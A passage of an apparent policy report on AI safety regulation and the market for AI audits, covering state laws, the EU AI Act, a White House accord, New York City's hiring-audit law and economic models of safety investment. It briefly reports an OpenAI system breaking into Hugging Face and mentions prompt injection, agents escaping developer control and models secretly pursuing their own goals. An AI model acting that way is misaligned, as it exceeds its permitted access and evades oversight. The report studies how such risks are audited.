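The fines are also small for these companies. The maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of the smallest covered company's yearly revenue. If each missed audit counts as one violation, a developer that skipped three would risk at most $7 million. The AI supplier in the earlier illustration needed about $5 million from each of ten developers over three years to recover its development costs, not including the cost of doing the audits. Fear of fines alone might not support that business. But skipping a required audit would also look bad to customers and investors, which probably matters more to most frontier developers.

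Several duties start in 2027 and mostly create work for a developer's own staff and lawyers. Frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Large frontier developers must also give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. Skadden writes that, apart from the audit, the act is generally similar to the frontier model laws in California and New York.

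### California and Virginia: rules for the sellers

In September 2026 California passed two laws about auditors, neither of which requires a developer to hire one. SB 813 lets the state designate auditors with proven expertise in AI risk as "independent verification organizations". By 1 January 2028, a state agency must publish the criteria for designation and decide when to suspend an auditor for conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor work. Companies can pay their auditors at market rates if the amount doesn't depend on the findings. Under the text of the law (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), no company has to undergo an audit to develop or operate AI in California. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the scheme a voluntary framework.

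The law does give developers a modest reason to buy an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. A developer that expects lawsuits might pay for one to help show it took care. How much it would pay depends on how courts treat that evidence, which nobody will know until such cases reach court.

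AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering, according to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules from the registry. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some requirements.

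Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. An early draft would have started in 2027 and barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law starts in 2029 and bars them only from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the client afterwards still has a reason to be lenient.

The two laws add costs for suppliers without guaranteeing any sales. Auditors will have to pay a registration fee and follow rules on independence, but developers will not have to buy anything. Careful auditors may still benefit if registration drives out dishonest competitors. The registry would also be useful if California later required audits, but it will open a year after the Illinois requirement begins.

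Virginia has done less. HB 797, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), requires a legislative commission to study whether a framework for independent verifiers is feasible. It must consider licensing verifiers only if it recommends a framework. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* suggests that legislators would be considering a licensing bill in early 2027 if the act works as intended. That forecast is optimistic, since the commission may recommend nothing. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised on the bills in Illinois and California.

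### Europe: mostly checking your own work

The EU's AI Act has applied in stages since 2024. Since August 2025 its rules have covered general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Every provider has to document its model, with some exceptions for open-source ones. Providers of the most capable models also have to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Providers can do the testing themselves.

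A European code of practice published in July 2025 gives AI companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the rules. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outside evaluators test their most capable models. They can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The code is probably the closest Europe has come to making frontier developers buy outside evaluations. But companies can show compliance in another way, and those that sign set their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable.

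Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission could, from August 2026, fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their yearly revenue. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, a hundred times the largest fine possible in Illinois.

Separate rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Their makers need a risk management process, technical records, human oversight and a formal check that the system meets the Act. For most stand-alone systems, the maker can do that check itself. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, and AI inside a product such as a medical device usually goes through the outside check the product already needs. So these rules will probably create more demand for legal advice and record-keeping software than for independent audits.

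The EU has also delayed the high-risk rules. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to VdA, a Portuguese law firm. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* notes that the change came "at the very last minute", nine days before the original deadline.

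### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an agreement with President Trump that includes promises of outside audits, internal controls on what their models can do, and a board committee to review progress. Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Trump called the agreement morally binding and that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

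The Accord originally had no deadlines. Its signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed on some in early December, according to The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held its first board review.

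According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026), the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This safety goal is timely, since an OpenAI system had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, earlier in the year. But the wording doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate or a way to test for it.

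The deadlines are also in an odd order, because the companies will hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due. An auditor may therefore sign a contract without knowing what it is supposed to check. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, and a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with almost anyone.

Auditors have objected to this. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors and calls the gap a giant loophole. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. Both auditors have a commercial interest in entry rules, which tend to favour established firms, and Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance. But Gujarat's cheap pollution audits show that the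 danger they describe is real.

The Accord has weaknesses, but it could bring auditors their first large contracts a year before Illinois requires any. Whether those contracts lead to serious work will depend on what the six companies want from them.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the only AI audit mandate with a measured record. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city have needed an independent bias audit every year. They must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days in advance (Langley 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*). The auditor can't have helped develop or use the tool, but it doesn't need a licence, and the employer can choose and pay it.

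The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races:

impact ratio = selection rate for one group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group.

If a tool selects 40% of men and 28% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 has complied with it and can keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a rejected applicant might use the figure in court. An accurate audit therefore offers an employer little benefit and may expose it to a costly lawsuit.

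Few employers published anything. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reported that an early search by a trade publication found results from five companies. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes a later, much larger search, in which 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the information a job applicant should be able to find. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about the tools, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

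The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some used no such tool, and the rest have a lot of discretion over whether the law covers them. It applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, which the city defined narrowly. The tool's output has to be the only factor in the decision, count for more than any other factor, or overrule other factors, including a person's conclusion. An employer whose recruiters also read the applications can conclude that it is exempt and doesn't have to tell anyone. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

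The same discretion makes the published results hard to interpret. Nearly all the audits Wright and colleagues found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have stopped using the tool or decided that the law did not apply to them. The count of 18 reports may also understate how many audits employers bought, since some employers may have kept theirs private.

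Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*) and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints and received two in two years. One reason for so few may be that its telephone line sent only three of the state's twelve test calls to the right place. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. These figures come from *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by a firm that sells compliance services.

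The comptroller's newsletter, which 100percentbronx (2025) reposted, adds that the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI. The system depends on complaints, but job applicants often did not know that a tool had screened them, so they had no reason to complain.

The size of the fines was probably a smaller problem. Each violation costs $500 to $1,500, and each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so a year of use could cost an employer about $180,000 to $550,000, probably far more than the audit. Employers could ignore the law because they were unlikely to get caught. That may change, since the city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, but better enforcement would not close the exemption or set a minimum ratio.

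### Few rules set a level of safety

The clearest safety requirements in this group are two new European bans. Since 2 December 2026, nobody in the EU may sell or use an AI system that generates intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The bans are in effect performance standards, so a developer might comply by buying a filter, retraining the model or removing the feature. A supplier with a better filter therefore has something to sell, much as makers of catalytic converters did.

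The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems require an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and technical standards are supposed to explain what that means in practice. If those standards include measurable limits, the rules will work like performance standards, but if they mainly describe how to manage and document risk, companies will spend their money on compliance paperwork.

The other rules are process requirements. New York City requires a measurement but no particular result. Illinois and the European code require tests or audits but let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable, and the Accord lets each company write its own minimum standards. Illinois does make the developer's chosen limit enforceable, so a company that sets a strict one needs tests that can detect a breach. None of these rules sets a single figure for every company, as the American emission limits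 of 1970 did for carmakers.

Legislators have good reason for this caution, because a numerical limit based on a bad test could reward developers for training models to pass that test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

### What a postponement costs a supplier

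The European delay most hurts the suppliers that prepared on time. To illustrate, ignoring interest, suppose a testing firm spends €3 million getting ready for the high-risk rules and expects to earn €2 million a year for three years once they apply, or €6 million in total. It should invest if it thinks the rules have more than a 50% chance of taking effect on time.

Now suppose legislators postpone the rules by 16 months after the firm has spent the €3 million. Keeping its specialists costs €1.5 million a year, or €2 million over the delay. The firm can't recover the €3 million, so it should stay in business if it still thinks the chance of the rules arriving is above 2/6, or 33%. But even if they arrive, its total profit will be €1 million, while a competitor that waited and prepared just before the new date would make €3 million.

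If the firm had known about the delay from the start but still had to prepare at the same time, it would have needed to be 83% sure of the rules before investing. Suppliers that remember the delay will invest later next time. Waiting makes sense for each supplier, but it could leave too few qualified testers when the rules apply, and regulated companies could use that shortage to argue for another delay.

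European suppliers had some warning, since the Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025. It did so mainly because the technical standards were late, so a supplier that had prepared early would have had to guess what to test for. Waiting for the standards may produce better tests, but the EU, unlike the EPA in 1973, did not set weaker interim requirements.

American suppliers face the same kind of uncertainty. Illinois has more than a year to amend its audit requirement before it takes effect, and Duball notes that Congress has already tried to override state AI rules. An audit firm deciding in December 2026 whether to hire specialists for 2028 therefore has to judge whether the requirement will survive and how many developers it will cover.

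## How much AI safety technology is bought without a mandate?

An audit firm that doubts a law will survive can still sell to companies that want testing for their own reasons. The demand a mandate creates is only what it adds to these voluntary sales. Suppose ten developers each spend $3 million a year on outside tests, and a new law leads each to spend $4 million. Total demand is then $40 million a year, but the law created only $10 million of it.

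Nobody has a good measure of how much AI safety technology companies buy without a mandate. Published figures range from under half a billion dollars to hundreds of billions, and most include purchases companies made because of a rule or because they expected one.

### What the market estimates count

The most detailed estimate covers Britain. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* estimates that AI assurance contributes £1.01 billion to the British economy. AI assurance means services that test, audit or certify AI systems and their makers. The figure is gross value added, which is sales minus what firms pay other firms for goods and services, so total sales must be higher.

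The consultancy did this work for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) counts 524 suppliers, of which only 84 specialise in assurance. The specialists contribute £0.36 billion of the total. The rest comes from firms with other main businesses, including 225 AI developers, so the total depends heavily on how much of these firms' work counts as assurance.

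*Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), by the research firm Gartner, forecasts worldwide spending on these platforms of $492 million in 2026 and over $1 billion by 2030. That is less than Frontier Economics found in one country, because Gartner counts only one kind of software. A governance platform keeps a list of a company's AI systems, checks them against the company's policies and stores evidence for regulators.

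At the other extreme, Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, cite a forecast of $276 billion for "AI assurance technologies" worldwide by 2030. This is hard to believe, because DSIT cites studies suggesting that the entire AI industry might reach $184 billion in 2024. Assurance alone would have to be 50% larger than that by 2030.

Forecasts also differ because small changes in assumed growth compound. Frontier Economics projects that the British market will reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it keeps growing as it did over the previous five years, which works out at about 18% a year. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* gives over £18.8 billion for the same year if barriers fall, which requires growth of about 30% a year from the same starting point.

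Other tallies count firms or the money they raise from investors. Perspective Economics' *AI and Software Cyber Security Market Analysis* found 66 firms in Britain that protect AI systems from attack, 14 of them specialists. New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market* adds up deals in testing, governance and security, though the company also sells a presentation about that market. Software Strategies Blog (2026) gives a much larger total for just ten firms that secure AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. But about three-quarters of that money went to Cyera and Saviynt, which mainly protect data and control who can log in.

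| Source | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Economics | £1.01 billion | Value added by assurance in Britain, 2024 |
| Gartner | $492 million | Worldwide spending on governance platforms, 2026 |
| Perspective Economics | £82 million | Investment in 14 British AI-security specialists, 2019–24 |
| New Market Pitch | $817 million | Investment in 33 deals, January 2025 to March 2026 |
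| Software Strategies Blog | $3.6 billion | All investment in ten agent-security firms up to March 2026 |

Nobody can sensibly add these figures together. Investment is also a bet on future sales, and some investors may be betting on future rules.

### Companies that protect themselves

The clearest voluntary demand is for security. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* reports that eight large security companies spent over $2 billion in 18 months buying start-ups that protect companies' AI systems. Palo Alto Networks alone paid $650 million for Protect AI. Such products block attacks like prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to trick a model, and stop models from leaking confidential data. A company that suffers such an attack loses its own data and money, so it has a reason to buy protection even if no law requires it.

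Businesses buy reliability for the same reason, since an agent that deletes the wrong files hurts the business that runs it. *Patronus AI raises $50M to stress-test AI agents* (Dina, 2026) describes a company that builds simulated digital worlds where businesses can test agents before using them.

Developers buy testing too. Alice, which raised $140 million in August 2026, attacks models from Anthropic, Google and Cohere to find their weaknesses, which is known as red teaming (Dina (2026), in *Schwartz*). Some developers buy the testing company instead. OpenAI agreed to acquire Promptfoo, whose software simulates attacks on models and agents, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*. The purchase shows that OpenAI values such tests, but it also makes an independent supplier part of a developer.

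### Why outside assurance sells slowly

Demand is weaker for assurance, where a company pays an outsider to judge its system. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, academics and campaigners, finds in *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* that regulation, liability or market expectations drive this demand, and that companies buy too little assurance for what it is worth. Pratt, in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, summarises the reasons for the low demand: companies see no clear regulatory expectations, know little about what assurers offer or about the risks of new systems, and worry about exposing their technology.

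At a workshop that Partnership on AI helped run, 52% of participants named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in the field. When asked what would help, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose transparency measures such as incident reporting. Many participants probably work in assurance and would gain from a law requiring it, so the poll is better evidence of what suppliers want than of what would work.

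DSIT found that most buyers want to protect their reputation. Specialist suppliers sell mainly to financial services, life sciences and pharmaceutical companies, which are used to managing risk. In DSIT's survey of 1,347 business leaders, 98% knew about risk assessments but only 35% knew about red teaming. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thinks assurance could also show investors that a company is less likely to suffer an expensive failure.

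Reputation protects the public only when people can connect a harm to the company that caused it. Concern for reputation also gives a company reason to buy tests it expects to pass. Assurers told Pratt that customers request monitoring after release less than any other service, although it can reveal failures that earlier tests missed.

### Governments and insurers as buyers

A public body may care about harm to other people even if a private buyer would not. According to Karner and colleagues, British police paid for independent tests of the accuracy and bias of live facial recognition. A biased system would wrongly identify members of the public, but the police would have to answer for the mistake. Karner and colleagues' 15 interviews suggest that defence and security bodies also want to check suppliers' claims and avoid errors that could kill people.

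How much business this brings outside testers depends on the agency's own skills. One British intelligence organisation does most of the work itself and uses outside tools only for specialist tests, while the armed forces have too few experts and rely more on contractors. Secrecy also makes it hard to explain requirements to new suppliers, so police tend to return to a few companies that already have security clearance.

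An earlier Partnership on AI report on demand for AI assurance recommends putting assurance requirements into government purchasing and funding rules, according to the summary in the group's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*. These requirements would work much like a mandate for companies that want government customers, but other companies could ignore them.

Insurers could create demand by asking for tests before they sell a policy. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes how insurers can require safety standards, charge careful clients less, audit them, and refuse to pay after gross negligence. Dawson and Wahl (2026), in *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market*, argue that this can create a financial incentive for AI safety. They write for Armilla, which sells AI insurance.

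Partnership on AI expects insurance to help eventually, but says insurers first need a better-developed assurance industry. It also expects policies to cover mainly legal liability. Sceptics worry that an insured company may take less care because someone else will pay for its mistakes (moral hazard).

Insurance does the least to encourage safety testing against the largest harms. A company with $10 billion in assets can't pay more than that if it causes a disaster that does $100 billion of damage. It therefore has little reason to insure against the other $90 billion, and no insurer will ask for tests to reduce a loss its policy doesn't cover.

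### Who pays to protect everyone else?

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a $5 million test would cut the chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The disaster would cost the developer $500 million and everyone else $50 billion. The test is worth only $2.5 million to the developer, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it, even though it is worth $252.5 million to society as a whole.

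Donors fill part of this gap. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced agents, relies on donations and a small contract with the EU's AI Office. It spent $8.2 million in 2025, according to Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*. Patronus raised about six times that amount in one funding round.

Other safety research organisations depend on philanthropy too. FAR.AI received commitments of over $30 million in 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 (Epoch AI, *Funders*). Developers and philanthropists both contributed to an AI Safety Fund, but its total since late 2023 is only a little over $10 million (Frontier Model Forum, *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*).

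These sums don't prove that developers would pay nothing. METR has not accepted money from AI companies, partly to keep its research accurate, although it makes heavy use of free access to their models. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for signs that they secretly pursue their own goals, became a commercial company because it saw fast-growing demand for its work. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about those evaluators' independence and the state of the science.

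Even without a mandate, developers may buy safety technology to protect their reputations, prepare for regulation, or act on their own concern about the risks. Any of these motives can lead to real safety work, but a developer can cut that work back when it delays a release.

### A model of who invests in safety

Most businesses use an AI model that another company built. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) examines how much the model's provider and the businesses that use it would pay for safety. In this setting, one provider sells access to its model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives customers bad legal advice, the travel agency bears the cost.

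The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each customer then negotiates its fee, adds safety training of its own and competes for sales. A customer's cost for each unit it sells is

cost = *a* + *b* ÷ (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*.

Here *n* and *k* are the amounts of safety data that the provider and the customer use, *b* measures how much accidents cost the customer, and *β* measures how quickly more data prevents them. The exponent *ρ* is below 1 because the provider's general data is less suited to each customer's task than the customer's own data.

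Each customer wants to reach a certain total, *K*, at which more data would cost more than it saved. It does whatever the provider has left undone:

*k* = *K* − *n*^*ρ*, or zero if the provider has already done enough.

Suppose *K* is 100 and *ρ* is 0.5. If the provider uses 1,600 pieces of data, it contributes 40 units of safety and each customer adds 60. If it uses 6,400, it contributes 80 and each customer adds 20.

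The provider may do too little because it pays for its safety work before it negotiates the fees, and then keeps only part of what that work is worth to customers. If customers pay a subscription and still do some safety work themselves, Tsoy's formulas imply that

provider's choice ÷ best choice for the industry's total profit = *φ*^(1/(1−*ρ*)),

where *φ* is the provider's share of the gains. With an even split and *ρ* at 0.5, the provider does a quarter of what would be best, or 1,600 instead of 6,400. The customers would all gain if they paid it to do more, but separate fee negotiations don't produce that deal. In this example the shortfall wastes money without making the product less safe, because every customer does 60 units of work when 20 would have been enough.

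Competition pushes customers in the other direction. A company with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Those sales benefit the company but not the industry as a whole, so companies invest more than would maximise their joint profit. With ten rivals selling fairly similar products (*γ* = 0.5 in Tsoy's notation) and *β* at 1, the formulas put investment at twice that level. Adding more competitors can still reduce each one's investment, because each then has less profit to protect. More competitors also give the provider more reason to invest, because one improvement then serves more customers.

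### What a minimum level would do

A rule requiring 80 units of safety in each customer's product would change nothing in this example, because the market already delivers 100. If the rule required 120, each customer would add 80 units instead of 60, and the provider would not cut back. Safety would rise and profits would fall. A very strict rule could lead customers to stop using the model.

Regulating the provider, by contrast, improves safety only once the rule goes beyond what customers would have added themselves. If a rule made the provider use 6,400 pieces of data, customers would reduce their own work from 60 units to 20, and the final product would be exactly as safe as before. The industry's total profit would rise, although the provider's own profit would fall.

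Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risk. The model covers ordinary errors that become rarer with more training data, and its main measure of welfare does not directly count harm to consumers from accidents. The model therefore applies to safety that businesses already have some reason to buy.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a weak rule can make products less safe. In its simplest model, a developer builds a general system, a specialist adapts it, and the two share the revenue, which rises with safety. Each side's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table shows the model's results for an even split.

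| Rule | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist's product must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the developer does, so a developer that did no safety work would lose revenue. If a rule requires the specialist to reach 0.4, the developer can leave all the safety work to the specialist. The rule then lowers safety by a fifth, even though everyone complies. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety.

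The third row resembles the strong version of the Porter hypothesis, because both regulated companies earn more. Both would gain if both did more safety work, but neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do it. The rule makes that promise binding.

The two models disagree mainly about what happens when the developer does less safety work. In Tsoy's model, customers make up the difference even without a rule, but in Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist does not. Which model is more realistic probably depends on the safety problem. A travel agency can train its chatbot not to give legal advice, but it may not be able to repair a flaw deep in the underlying AI model. Neither paper tests its model on data from real companies, so the backfiring result is better treated as a warning about weak rules that apply only to specialists than as a forecast.

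### Where only a rule would create demand

In both models, the companies don't invest in safety if accidents cost them nothing. This is the case when *b* is zero in Tsoy's formula, and when safety brings in no revenue in Laufer and colleagues' model. Real developers invest somewhat more, because they care about their reputations and sometimes about the harm itself.

Private demand is probably enough to create a market for protection against prompt injection, data leaks and unreliable agents. A mandate might speed up sales to companies that have not noticed these risks, but most of the spending would have happened anyway.

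Without a mandate, companies will probably buy only some of the safety technology needed to address biased hiring tools or bad medical advice. Lawsuits and bad publicity give them some reason to test, especially in industries used to managing risk. But people harmed by an AI system often can't tell that it was responsible, and a company may prefer not to test because a court could use the results against it.

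The case for a mandate is strongest when nearly all of the harm would fall on outsiders, as when a model helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. Developers test for these dangers voluntarily, but they decide how much testing to buy, what evaluators may see and whether a bad result delays a release. A law could require three things the market doesn't reliably provide: a minimum amount of testing, continued monitoring after release and publication of the results.

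Some technology may protect both its buyer and other people. Apollo Research is building tools that monitor AI coding agents, and it expects what it learns to carry over to more powerful systems. A business might buy such a tool to protect its code from damage by an agent, and the same tool might catch an agent that is trying to escape control. If so, private customers could pay for much of the development, and a mandate would be needed mainly to make companies use the tool where the danger is to other people.

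The existing market is also a poor guide to what companies would buy if no government were likely to regulate AI. Gartner attributes the growth in governance platforms largely to regulation. DSIT notes that British buyers increasingly look to the EU's AI Act and New York City's hiring law when they choose assurance services. *Ensuring Trustworthy AI*, a study by the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, reports that suppliers stressed the importance of clear, strong regulation. Some of today's voluntary spending is therefore a response to mandates, including foreign mandates and those that have not yet taken effect.

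## Would binding rules build a good AI testing and auditing industry?

Developers have little financial reason to test for harms that mainly affect other people. A law requiring them to hire auditors would increase testing firms' revenue, but a good industry would also have to find dangers that developers had missed or played down. Supporters of a mandate point to finance, where independent reviewers have long checked confidential work. Sceptics answer that AI has few frontier developers, few qualified testers and no agreed way to measure whether a model is safe.

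### A plan for frontier audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan in which auditors would use confidential information to check a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with relevant standards. The audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. Auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can do damage even when only the developer's own staff are using it.

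Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and consider risks across the company. At level 4, they could rule out serious deception by the developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. They say nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

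Auditors would need to interview staff and examine model internals, training records and decisions about computing power. Developers could protect secrets by letting only a few auditors read the most sensitive material, and only on the developer's premises. A finding would lapse once its assumptions stopped being true, and a major release or serious incident would trigger a new review.

Brundage and colleagues also want an accreditation programme, with separate endorsements for different specialities, and a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. They model this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

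They recommend changes to insurance and government purchasing to speed up adoption. But they warn that if only some developers take part, the careful ones bear the cost and the public remains exposed to risks from the rest. That is a good argument for an eventual requirement. Several co-authors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. These organisations could gain business or influence from such a rule.

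### Private regulators that compete

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a more radical scheme in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes that developers must achieve and license private companies as regulators. Each developer would have to buy regulation from one of these companies, which would write the detailed rules and check that the developer followed them. The government would supervise the companies and could withdraw their licences.

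A private regulator that found a cheaper way to achieve the same safety would win customers, so it would have a reason to invest in better tests. But developers might choose the most lenient regulator, as factories in Gujarat chose lenient auditors. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking outcomes.

Outcomes are hard to check when the harm is rare. Suppose a lax regulator has four clients, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year. The chance of no disasters over five years is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the government would usually see a clean record and renew the regulator's licence. The government would have to judge the regulator on something more frequent, such as near misses or failed tests, and the records of those would come from the developers.

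### What bank supervisors required

American bank regulation offers a precedent that lasted fifteen years. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the mathematical models banks use, for example to estimate whether a borrower will repay. They told banks to have each model validated by people who had not built it. These people needed enough expertise to find the model's flaws and enough authority to get them fixed, which the agencies called "effective challenge". The guidance was not formally binding, but bank examiners could criticise a bank that fell short, so banks treated it much like a rule.

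Large banks set up validation departments, and consultants sold the same service to banks that lacked the staff. Banks and their service providers relied heavily on the guidance, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Most validators worked for the bank whose models they checked, so they were independent of the developers but not of the bank.

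It is hard to judge how good their work was, because a validator who stops a bad model leaves little public evidence. A well-known failure came within a year of the guidance. In January 2012 JPMorgan's validators approved a new model for measuring the risk of a trading portfolio in London, and the reported risk fell by about half. The model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and it contained a calculation error. The bank lost more than $6 billion on the portfolio that year, and its own inquiry found that the review had not been rigorous enough. The traders had wanted the model approved quickly, and a frontier developer's auditor would face similar pressure.

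Supervisors withdrew the guidance on 17 April 2026. Its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. Examiners will not criticise a bank for ignoring the new guidance, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", although the agencies plan to ask for public comments on how banks use them.

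Banks will probably keep many of their validators, since a bad credit model loses the bank money. An AI auditor looking for dangers to people outside the company could not count on the same demand if legislators withdrew the mandate. The supervisors' caution about generative AI suggests that experience validating older models will not carry over easily.

### A handful of customers

Frontier auditors would have very few clients. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents escape control inside four companies that build them: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Six companies signed the White House Accord.

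This affects whether a supplier enters the market and whether it reports honestly. The table uses the earlier example of a supplier that spends $50 million preparing and then sells for three years. The last column applies the earlier rule for when honest reporting is profitable. It assumes that every client is worth the same, an unfavorable report loses the auditor one client, and an auditor caught lying loses them all.

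| Developers served | Yearly margin needed from each if the law is certain | The same if the law has a 50% chance | Chance of being caught above which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.7 million | $3.3 million | 10% |
| 6 | $2.8 million | $5.6 million | 17% |
| 4 | $4.2 million | $8.3 million | 25% |

Frontier developers can afford these margins. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, by the Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026), reports that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on evaluation, safeguard testing and related work. That is an average of at least $200 million a year each, while METR spent $8.2 million in total in 2025. A small number of rich customers can therefore support an industry. The greater danger is that an auditor with four clients depends too heavily on each one to risk upsetting it. Assigning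 auditors to developers, as the Gujarat experiment did with factories, would remove most of that pressure.

A wider mandate could add customers by covering businesses that build products on frontier models. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a business is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. The small market for frontier audits would therefore limit the quality of audits in the larger one.

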